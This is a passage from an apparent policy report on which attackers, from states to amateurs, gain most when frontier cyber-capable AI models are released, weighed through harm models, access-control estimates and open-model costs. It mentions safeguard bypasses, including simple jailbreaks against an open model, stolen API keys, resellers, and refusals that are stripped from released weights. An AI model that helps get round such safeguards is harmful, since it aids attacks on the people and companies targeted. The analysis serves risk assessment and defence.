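Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with other AI models, though, not with intelligence agency staff. A model can be seven months ahead of every other AI and still do nothing that the NSA's experts couldn't. The agencies' own behaviour is better evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to cut the company off. British intelligence said it had access to the model through AISI. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) relays the newspaper's report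 that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to put the model to use.

The NSA probably wouldn't have gone to this trouble if it already had something as good. It is less clear what the agency used the model for. Most organisations with access were looking for flaws in their own systems, and the NSA may have been doing the same. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* says it was using the model for attacks, but Small Wars Journal calls offensive use unconfirmed.

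Once the NSA had Mythos Preview, a public release would have added little to what the agency could do. James Lewis's premise that leading states already have such capabilities had become true of the US, at least partly because Anthropic had shared the model. We can't infer from this whether states that Anthropic hadn't given access also had such capabilities.

### Which states could match it?

China is the only other country whose companies build models near the frontier. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The test measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in browser software. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it gained full control in none of the 41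 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

These results probably understate what Chinese agencies can do. The agencies may have unreleased or stolen models, and they certainly have experts. Uren argues that open models already speed up expert hackers' work, even though the models can't run a whole campaign alone. An agency might therefore get much of the benefit of Mythos Preview by combining a weaker model with its own staff. It would still need their time, which the November 2025 group seems to have wanted to save.

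Other states are unlikely to be able to build an equivalent model. The US and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A government that could just afford to build today's best model would need four to 12 times as much money to build the best model two years from now. Buying access is risky. In June 2026, government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models without warning after the US government restricted exports of them.

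"States" therefore covers governments in very different positions:

| Kind of state | What it can use without a public release | What a release of a frontier model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Leading agencies with early access, such as the NSA | The model itself and expert staff | Mainly cover |
| Leading agencies without access, such as China's | Expert staff, weaker models and perhaps stolen ones | A lead of some months and a great deal of labour |
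| Middling programmes, such as North Korea's | Small skilled teams and weaker models | Labour, and exploits that few of their staff could write |
| States that buy their tools | Commercial spyware and weaker models | Abilities that they could not build, if they can find people to use them |

CSIS's argument about mid-level attackers also applies to mid-level state programmes, which probably gain most per skilled employee. Governments that buy their tools start with less capability. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that African states can't build the most capable models and currently can't obtain them or use them in cyber operations.

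A government that depends on downloads has to wait for an open model of equal strength, just as an amateur does, so both have the same λ in Commey's formula. If the government can pay for hardware, give its users targets and protect them from arrest, its *q* is higher and it gains more than the amateur. This fits poorly with the claim that releases mainly help criminals, because many of the attackers with no substitute would be governments.

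### Why one risk model shows espionage falling

Murray and colleagues modelled an OC5 operation in which a state's best hackers steal missile and aircraft designs from a large defence company. Their model predicted fewer attacks, a slightly lower chance of success and less total harm with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI.

The simulated experts behind these estimates reasoned that AI tools would slow a top team down and sometimes mislead it. The invented passwords in the November 2025 campaign show that this can happen, although a skilled team can stop using a tool that doesn't help. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, so if each falls by 10 percent, total harm falls by 34 percent.

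Part of the fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the estimates for a world without AI and left out rare, extreme outcomes. Suppose the original estimate is a 90 percent chance of ten attacks a year and a 10 percent chance of 100, which averages 19. An expert who expects no change but gives only a narrow range around ten will seem to predict that attacks fall by almost half.

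The result also depends on how capable the AI is. In the same model, total harm rises again once AI can solve every task in two benchmarks. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on one of them, Cybench. The best AI systems may therefore already be past the level at which total harm is predicted to fall.

Harm could rise even if the number of attacks really fell. An agency that cuts its attempts from ten to eight but raises its chance of success from 20 to 30 percent goes from 2 successful thefts to 2.4, on average. It might also choose better targets, or use AI to find the one valuable design among millions of stolen files. The count also depends on how we define an attack, since the November 2025 campaign could count as one attack or 30. In the model by Murray and colleagues, harm fell along with the number of attacks, but a defender who knew only that there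 were fewer attacks could not conclude that the danger had fallen.

### When does the premise hold?

States are least likely to gain from the release of a finished tool that a leading agency already has or could quickly write, such as the NSA backdoor that Chinese hackers were using before it leaked, or the LAMEHUG malware's commands. Even then, the agency may welcome the public version, because using a tool that anyone can get helps hide who is behind an attack.

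The premise is much weaker for an AI model that can do skilled work. An agency may know how to do everything the model does and still gain a great deal, because it has more targets than staff to work on them. The premise would hold in full only if the agency had its own equally capable model and enough computing power to use it as widely as it wanted.

Which agencies have such a model changes from month to month. In April 2026 the US had one in Mythos Preview, and China probably did not yet have one. Most other governments would get one only when somebody released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and by then criminals would have it too.

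## Which tier's gain causes the most harm?

An AI model might save a state agency years of skilled work and still do less damage in its hands than in those of a million fraudsters. To compare the tiers by harm, we can multiply yearly attempts (*N*), the chance of success (*p*) and the damage per success (*h*), as before, and add up the results for every kind of attack:

*H* = Σ (*N* × *p* × *h*)

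The harm that a release adds is the difference between this sum with the release and without it. If the damage per success stays the same, the added harm for each kind of attack has two parts:

(new attempts × new success rate × *h*) + (existing attempts × rise in success rate × *h*)

### A sum over five tiers

Anterola and colleagues did this calculation for an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, assuming that anyone could use it through its provider's servers. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reached that estimate by scaling up surveys of British businesses and American individuals. Individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose or spend another $200 billion on attacks, and defence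 costs about $100 billion.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack in five tiers. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10 percent succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each. They assumed that AI adds 20 percent more attempts, and that 12 percent of these succeed:

0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

The table gives the totals for each tier. Tiers 1 and 2 roughly match the low band, tier 3 the middle band, and tiers 4 and 5 the top band.

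| Tier | Kinds of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 22% |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.25 billion | 17% |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion | 12% |
| 4 | Zero-day attacks on well-defended organisations, break-ins through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.4% |
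| 5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, national-scale break-ins | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.03% |

The low band accounts for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion in added harm, or 73 percent. It leads because its attackers make far more attempts. In the model, attackers make 100 million attempts a year in tier 1 and only 72 in tier 5, where each success causes at least $3 billion in harm. Taken at face value, this supports the prediction that low-resource attackers do most of the added harm.

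### How much depends on the inputs

Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and adjusted the ten rows to add up to $500 billion. They describe the low tiers' lead as a modelling choice rather than a finding. The total matters less here, because doubling it would double every tier's gain and leave the ranking unchanged.

The gain in the top band is tiny because the estimate assumes that a Mythos-level model gives little help to operations that need rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent. It also assumes that the extra attempts in tiers 4 and 5 come from less skilled newcomers, at most 1 percent of whom succeed. The $0.25 billion is therefore mostly an estimate of what happens when weaker attackers try elite attacks, and is weak evidence of what states gain.

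The calculation also leaves out the second part of the added harm, which comes from existing attempts succeeding more often. For example, it doesn't count the added harm when a state hacker uses AI to break into more of his usual targets. If AI raised the success rate of existing top-band operations by a quarter, for example from 20 to 25 percent, their $90 billion baseline would grow by $22.5 billion, which is more than the middle band's $18 billion.

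This comparison favours the top band because the middle band's $18 billion excludes any improvement in its existing attacks. If those attacks succeeded as often as the new AI-assisted ones, the middle band's gain would rise to $48 billion, and the top band would need a rise in success of about 53 percent to overtake it. The assumption about states therefore determines whether their gain is negligible or large, but a moderate improvement would not put them ahead of the middle band if we count improvements to existing attacks for every tier.

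The next table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Each row changes only what it describes.

| Assumption | Low band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $49.65 billion | $18 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Existing attempts improve in the low and middle bands, and by a quarter in the top band | $116 billion | $48 billion | $22.75 billion |
| Ransomware against small companies counts as middle-band crime | $41.4 billion | $26.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
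| Defenders' own AI prevents 75 percent of the added low-band harm | $12.4 billion | $18 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Only 8.4 percent of the new middle-band attacks succeed | $49.65 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| A model as capable as GPT-5.5 is already public | $0 | $12 billion | $0 |

The published figures assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against phishing and common malware, which the low band uses to do its damage. If defensive AI prevented more than about 64 percent of the low band's added harm and none of the middle band's, the middle band would add the most harm.

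The 8.4 percent conflicts with the 60 percent success rate that the model uses for the middle band, and the conflict is unresolved. Anterola and colleagues took the 60 percent from Mythos Preview's results on AISI's 32-step network attack, which had no active defenders. They got 8.4 percent by multiplying estimates for the separate stages of a real attack. They acknowledge that both numbers are meant to measure the same thing. The 8.4 percent also conflicts with the model's assumption that half of existing middle-band attacks already succeed without AI.

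The last row matters most for a release decision, because it measures the gain against a substitute that attackers already have. In the model, only the middle band's success rate depends on how the AI performs in AISI's exercise, while the low band gets the same help from any AI. Even an AI that never finished the exercise would add $49.9 billion. If the public already had an AI at the level of GPT-5.5, which finished two of ten attempts, releasing a Mythos-level AI would add $12 billion, all of it in the middle band. That split is partly an artefact, since a better AI would presumably help fraudsters a little too. But the comparison shows that most of the low band's apparent gain comes from AI in general rather than from the newest AI.

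Past attacks suggest that the five-tier model sets the top band's baseline too high and may set its gain from a release far too low. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. The model assumes 12 attempts a year at a national-scale break-in, each with a 10 percent chance of success and $10 billion in damage if it succeeds. That implies more than one attack as costly as NotPetya every year, although NotPetya was plausibly the costliest in history. If the governments that blamed North Korea and Russia were right, two states did about $11 billion of damage with tools from a single leak, 44 times what the model adds to the top band in a year. A leaked exploit is a different kind of release from an AI model, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that states gain almost nothing.

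The model also omits much of the harm that spies do, because the $500 billion excludes stolen intellectual property and harm to national security. Lukosiute and colleagues left out these losses because they are hard to estimate. A company that discovers a theft may not know for years what the thieves took or how they will use it.

Better crime statistics are unlikely to show soon which tier's gain causes the most harm. An extra $67.9 billion would be a rise of about 14 percent, much smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to directly detect gradual increases caused by AI.

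### What the experts expected in nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the inputs. They modelled nine scenarios in three situations: without useful AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a stronger AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Each scenario required about 50 of these estimates per person in each round, so the experts rated only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. They then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and combined them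 to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

| Scenario | Expected harm with the AI of late 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | Up, with the largest proportional rise | Many more attacks and better success |
| OC2 data theft with bought passwords | Up | Many more attacks, but no better success |
| OC2 sale of access to company networks | Up | Better success |
| OC3 attacks that knock websites offline | Up | Better success |
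| OC3 ransomware, small companies | Up | More attackers and many more successful attacks |
| OC3 ransomware, large companies | Down | Slightly more successful attacks, but lower expected ransoms |
| OC4 sabotage of a smaller power company | Up | Better success |
| OC4 sabotage of a large power company | Up | A smaller rise in successful attacks than against the smaller company |
| OC5 espionage | Down | Fewer attacks and slightly worse success |

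Expected harm was higher with the stronger AI than with the AI of late 2025. For example, the simulated experts thought the AI of late 2025 could not give much help with the sophisticated exploits needed against a large power company, but the stronger AI probably could.

The two ransomware scenarios involve similar crews at the same level, yet expected harm rose in one and fell in the other, so the target may matter as much as the attacker's tier. The results are also ratios, so they don't show which tier adds the most harm. We can't simply add up the scenarios either, because Murray and colleagues kept each one narrow to make it easier to estimate.

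In the scenario that both groups rated, the estimated harm depended heavily on the choice of expert. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the human experts expected an increase in harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

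Phishing may therefore have the largest rise partly because it is the only scenario human experts were asked about. The ranking could change if humans gave higher figures for some scenarios than for others. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that an input would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

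### Why averages can hide a catastrophe

The human experts also put more weight on extreme outcomes. In their estimates for ransomware, the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the possible losses, because a few very bad but very unlikely outcomes pulled it up.

Suppose one tier carries out 10,000 attacks a year that cost $1 million each. Another tier has a 1 percent chance each year of carrying out a single attack that costs $1 trillion. Both have an expected harm of $10 billion a year. But the second tier has a 90 percent chance of doing no damage over ten years, so anyone judging by past attacks would probably think it harmless.

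One solution is to estimate the chance that harm will exceed a given amount. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer this to an average, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also calls it a useful output of risk models. In the example, the chance of losing more than $100 billion in a year is zero for the first tier and 1 percent for the second.

If we apply this measure only to single attacks, it misses catastrophes made up of many small losses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant said that attacks involving AI already cost far more than the study's "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year. This is one person's judgement, but it is plausible if cybercrime costs around $500 billion. A release decision needs to account for both the expected total loss and the chance of an extreme event.

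### Could one hacker cause a catastrophe?

Computer worms could let weak attackers do enormous damage. Halstead and Righetti say the main obstacle is obtaining an "elite exploit", which, like EternalBlue, can spread by itself through widely used software and give the attacker extensive control. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. Since some individuals released worms when they could, we can't assume that the low band would hold back if AI restored the ability.

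In 2025 Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with excellent forecasting records. They asked what would happen if an AI that anyone could download, and that had no safeguards, allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months. In this scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

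The five-tier model can't represent this danger, because it assumes that each successful attack by tiers 1 and 2 does at most $550,000 of damage. A lone hacker whose worm did $10 billion of damage would do as much harm as a million successful phishing attacks. Adding such worms to the model could increase the low band's share considerably, even if almost no one in that band ever released one.

The worm estimates are rough. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 participants, who disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-tier attackers were. The survey also predates Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. The worst case may also be much worse than anything so far. A kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven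 hours, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could each have cost around $100 billion.

Some cyber catastrophes would still require a state's resources. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarises a 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, which defines a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as one that leaves around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. In Murray and colleagues' scenario involving a large power company, even the OC4 team cuts off only about a million customers, and it wants to avoid damage so severe that it would clearly provoke retaliation. A state's growing capability might therefore cause little extra harm for years, until a war changed what it was willing to do.

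### Biological weapons

In ordinary crime, well-resourced attackers usually do more damage per success, so amateurs can match their total damage only by being more numerous. A contagious disease could spread without further effort from the attacker, so the damage may depend very little on who started it. Even a small rise in amateurs' chance of success could then matter more than all the harm AI adds through cybercrime.

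Suppose 1,000 people a year try to start an epidemic, and AI raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Nearly all of them still fail, and no practical trial could detect such a small improvement. But the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 1 percent to 2 percent. If an epidemic costs $10 trillion, expected harm rises by $100 billion a year, more than the $67.9 billion in the cyber model.

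With ten attempts a year instead of 1,000, the same improvement would add only $1 billion. We have no good way to choose between these numbers. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons but concluded that it could not yet produce an estimate. Researchers can check their assumptions about cybercrime against real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that all three inputs (attempts, success rate and damage) are guesses.

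The available evidence is mostly about the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI helps most with information, while the main remaining obstacles are physical work and practical skill. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, so it doubles if AI raises the chance of planning correctly from 50 to 100 percent. After that, better planning advice can't raise the overall chance further. If two later stages still have a 1 percent chance each, the overall chance is at most 1 in 10,000.

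This protection could weaken, because laboratory automation may replace some of the practical skill. An attacker who can try several routes through a stage also has a better chance of completing it than any single route offers. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent.

Trials have not shown a steady rise in how much AI helps with the whole process. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, but the testers judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. A higher protocol score also doesn't mean an equally large rise in the chance of a successful attack.

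Even here, amateurs might not add the most danger. A team of trained biologists may already be able to do the practical work, so a little help with the one step it can't do could matter more than a great deal of help for a beginner. Anterola and colleagues point out that many current tests focus on novices, which leaves the gain for such teams largely unmeasured.

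## How do access controls and open weights change which tier gains?

The estimates of harm from AI-assisted cybercrime assumed that anyone could use the model through its provider's servers. Anterola and colleagues also estimated how the harm would change if the provider released the same model differently. They set each tier's exposure under this public hosted access at 1, so an exposure of 0.5 means AI adds half as much harm through that tier.

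| Form of release | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier | Who can still misuse the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Dishonest employees and anyone able to steal it |
| Trusted access | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | Attackers who can pass as approved users |
| Public hosted access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Anyone whose requests get through |
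| Public hosted access | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anyone, until the provider bans them |
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | Anyone who can run it |

Restricting a model to internal use stops nearly all attackers, although states are the most able to steal it. Trusted access stops almost all amateurs but is much less effective against states. Filters roughly halve every tier's exposure. Releasing open weights excludes only attackers who can't run the model.

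Each number is meant to combine five factors:

exposure = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access is how easily attackers in that tier can reach the model. Capability is how much of the model's ability they can then use, and throughput is how much work they can give it. Detection failure is the chance that the provider doesn't notice them. Leakage covers other routes to the model, such as stealing it.

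Under trusted access, Anterola and colleagues put the access factor at 0.01 for the lowest tier, because few amateurs would pass an identity check. They put it at nearly 1 for the highest tier, because state hackers can pose as legitimate users. If we ignore leakage, the next three factors must multiply to about 0.1 for both tiers, so nearly all the difference between amateurs and states comes from who gets access.

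These numbers are guesses. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors" and want companies to treat them as targets for an audit. A proper estimate would require measuring, for example, how often identity checks accept the wrong people and how often attackers take over approved accounts.

If the guesses are roughly right, trusted access makes the middle band the source of the most harm, instead of the low band. The total harm added by AI falls from $67.9 billion a year to about $0.32 billion. The low band's share falls from 73 to 45 percent, and the middle band's rises from 27 to 51 percent. Moving the model from trusted access to open weights would raise exposure 2,000-fold for the lowest tier and about 22-fold for the highest. This supports the argument that releases mainly help attackers with few resources, at least when we measure the gain as a ratio.

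### Do identity checks and refusals stop the same people?

Identity checks should stop amateurs more often than spies. An amateur usually has no company, professional record or employer to vouch for him, while a state can supply its spies with all of these.

It is less clear which attackers refusals stop. In the exposure table, filters reduce the highest tier's exposure to 0.45 and the lowest tier's only to 0.60, even though experts' narrower questions may get past refusals more easily. Anterola and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because a request for a fraudulent email looks much like a request for an ordinary one, while a request for help attacking a power station is easier to recognise.

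The man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies is evidence that refusals can fail to stop even a careless user. Uren reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren says this is because criminal hacking and legitimate security work look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's intent. Identity checks are useful partly because they provide some of that context.

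Safeguards also vary greatly between models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested simple ways to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. If their result holds more widely, good refusals stop casual users more than states, because casual users know only simple methods.

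Stolen keys and illegal resellers weaken all of these controls, because even a provider that has checked its customer thoroughly may not know who is using the account. The French-speaking activist who attacked political parties used other people's keys to Claude, and the NCSC named resellers as one cause of the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Suppose leaks of this kind add 0.01 to every tier's exposure under trusted access. The highest tier's exposure rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, but the lowest tier's rises elevenfold, from 0.001 to 0.011. Total added harm triples to about $1 billion, and the low band again accounts for most of it, at 64 percent. A small leak helps amateurs most because the identity check was keeping out far more of them. However, the two real examples involved ordinary commercial access, and a provider can watch a few hundred trusted customers more closely than millions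 of ordinary ones.

### How long do the controls last?

Access controls on a closed model matter less once people can download an equally good one. In July 2026, AISI used two kinds of test to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from an earlier six to ten.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it ran fewer simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether the open model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it is worse at carrying out long plans. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that the model was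 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

Later estimates of how far GLM-5.3, released in August, trails leading American systems seem to disagree. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the US government put the gap at around four months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

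Much of this disagreement may come from measuring the gap to different end dates. March and April were six to seven months before October, but only four to five months before GLM-5.3 came out. The gap grows by a month every month until somebody releases a better open model, and then it suddenly shrinks. The shorter figure matters to an attacker waiting for an open equivalent of a particular closed model, while a defender who wants to know how far behind such attackers are today needs the longer one.

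The shorter wait for an open equivalent reduces what amateurs gain when a company releases a closed model to everyone, and it also reduces the protection from keeping the model closed. For an average wait of eight months, the middle of AISI's 2025 range, Commey's formula gives the release a value to amateurs of 69 percent of *q* after three months. For a wait of five and a half months, the middle of the July range, the value is 58 percent.

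GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with the models that alarmed governments in the spring. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic found that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. But the best closed models are now more capable. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on AISI's Zero Energy network, so an open model at the level of the older GPT-5.5 would probably fail too.

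Z.ai also tried a short period of trusted access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's delay was the same for every tier, and anyone could download the model afterwards.

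Governments could further delay some attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If the final rules covered open weights, amateurs and gangs outside China might lose their best free models, while Chinese agencies would presumably keep them.

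### Who can afford to run an open model?

Open models are usually cheaper to use as well as harder to control. The table uses AISI's prices to show how many runs of a long simulated attack fit within $1,000, an amateur's budget on RAND's scale. In each run, the model reads and writes up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text).

| Model | Cost per long run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | About $85 | 11 |
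| GLM-5.2 (open) | About $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | 840 |

These are prices per run, whether or not the attack works, and DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than the other two. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models solved every time. On those, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the open model was still about 45 times cheaper. GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than Opus 4.6.

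Low prices help attackers who want to try simple attacks on many victims, as much of the low band does. A ransomware crew with $1 million to spend doesn't care whether a run costs $85 or $1. The crew will pay for an expensive model if it gives them a better chance of getting into a large company.

More advanced attacks are also becoming affordable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built working attacks that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page. An amateur would spend his entire budget on this and still have to get people to open the page before they received the update.

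These prices are for models that somebody else runs. An attacker who pays a hosting company has to trust it not to watch or report him, which removes one of the main attractions of open weights. The amount of hardware he would need to run a model privately depends on the model's size. The table is based on one byte of memory for each parameter (a number the model learns in training) and 80 gigabytes of memory for each accelerator (a specialised AI chip).

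| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | Under 30 billion | Under 30 gigabytes | One, or a good home computer |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 320 gigabytes | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | 3,000 gigabytes | 38 |

These are minimums because a model also needs working memory, though compression can reduce the total. If each accelerator rents for $2 an hour, 38 of them cost about $1,800 a day. An amateur can't afford that for long, but a ransomware group or a government easily can. The flat exposure of 2 for open weights is therefore hard to believe for the largest models, since it implies that amateurs and states benefit equally. The hardware requirement favours the middle and top bands, at least until criminals who rent clusters start selling access to others.

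The largest open models are also not always the best at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, but an attacker who could afford the hardware in July still got a model much weaker than the best closed ones.

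### Small models are enough for many frauds

Fraudsters can often do without these large models. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) broke down real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and fake images into the texts, recordings and pictures that an AI would have to produce. Puri then measured the computing needed to make each item with models of under 30 billion parameters, and varied the assumptions to get a range for each campaign. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

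One case was a network of automated accounts that posted between 50,000 and 100,000 messages about Brexit. A small model can write that many short messages quickly.

The study measured whether small models can produce enough material, and Puri admits that nobody has fully proved it would be good enough. There is some evidence that it would be. In one experiment that Puri cites, a model with only 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people identified computer-generated faces only about 60 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing. Puri also examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

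Governments can't easily stop this by restricting computing power. Puri also measured five ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, and each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the fraudsters would therefore block all five ordinary uses too.

Access controls are of limited use against the low band, which does much of its damage through phishing and other fraud. Keeping the newest model away from a fraudster barely hinders him if last year's small model writes equally convincing emails. Controls on the newest models do more to hinder amateurs who want to break into computers, because small models are much worse at that.

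### Whom does it slow to remove hacking from a model's training?

A company that wants to publish weights can try to make the model itself less dangerous. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and practice exercises but kept general programming. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5 percent.

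The 9.5-point drop in the success rate doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. If an attack required ten such tasks in a row, and each succeeded at these rates, the chance of completing all ten would fall from 37 to 12 percent. Retrying would remove most of that difference if the failures were random, but it wouldn't help if the model simply couldn't do the tasks it failed.

Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data should slow an amateur most, because he can't supply what is missing. An expert can, and a state can afford to train the model further on its own material. Filtered training is therefore more selective than refusals, which AISI says people can often remove easily once they have the weights. But K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so even an amateur who switched to it would gain something.

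Filtering also matters less while an unfiltered substitute is available. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about two months when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so an attacker who found the new model unhelpful could use GLM-5.3, which also needs far less hardware. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which would still let it release a model that hacks about as well as those already available. Filtering would slow amateurs for more than a few months only if the other companies that publish strong open models did it too.

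## How should a release decision weigh the tiers?

Identity checks, refusals and filtered training each slow some attackers more than others. A company that chooses among them is therefore also choosing which attackers to slow most, even if it never mentions attackers in its rules.

### What developers' own rules count

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They promise to apply stronger safeguards before releasing a model that reaches a threshold, and sometimes during its development. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its wording of OpenAI's cyber thresholds comes from Anterola and colleagues.

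| Developer | Attackers it names | Cyber threshold | Can it count what rivals have released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None in its cyber thresholds | "High" if the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help | Yes, as "marginal risk" |
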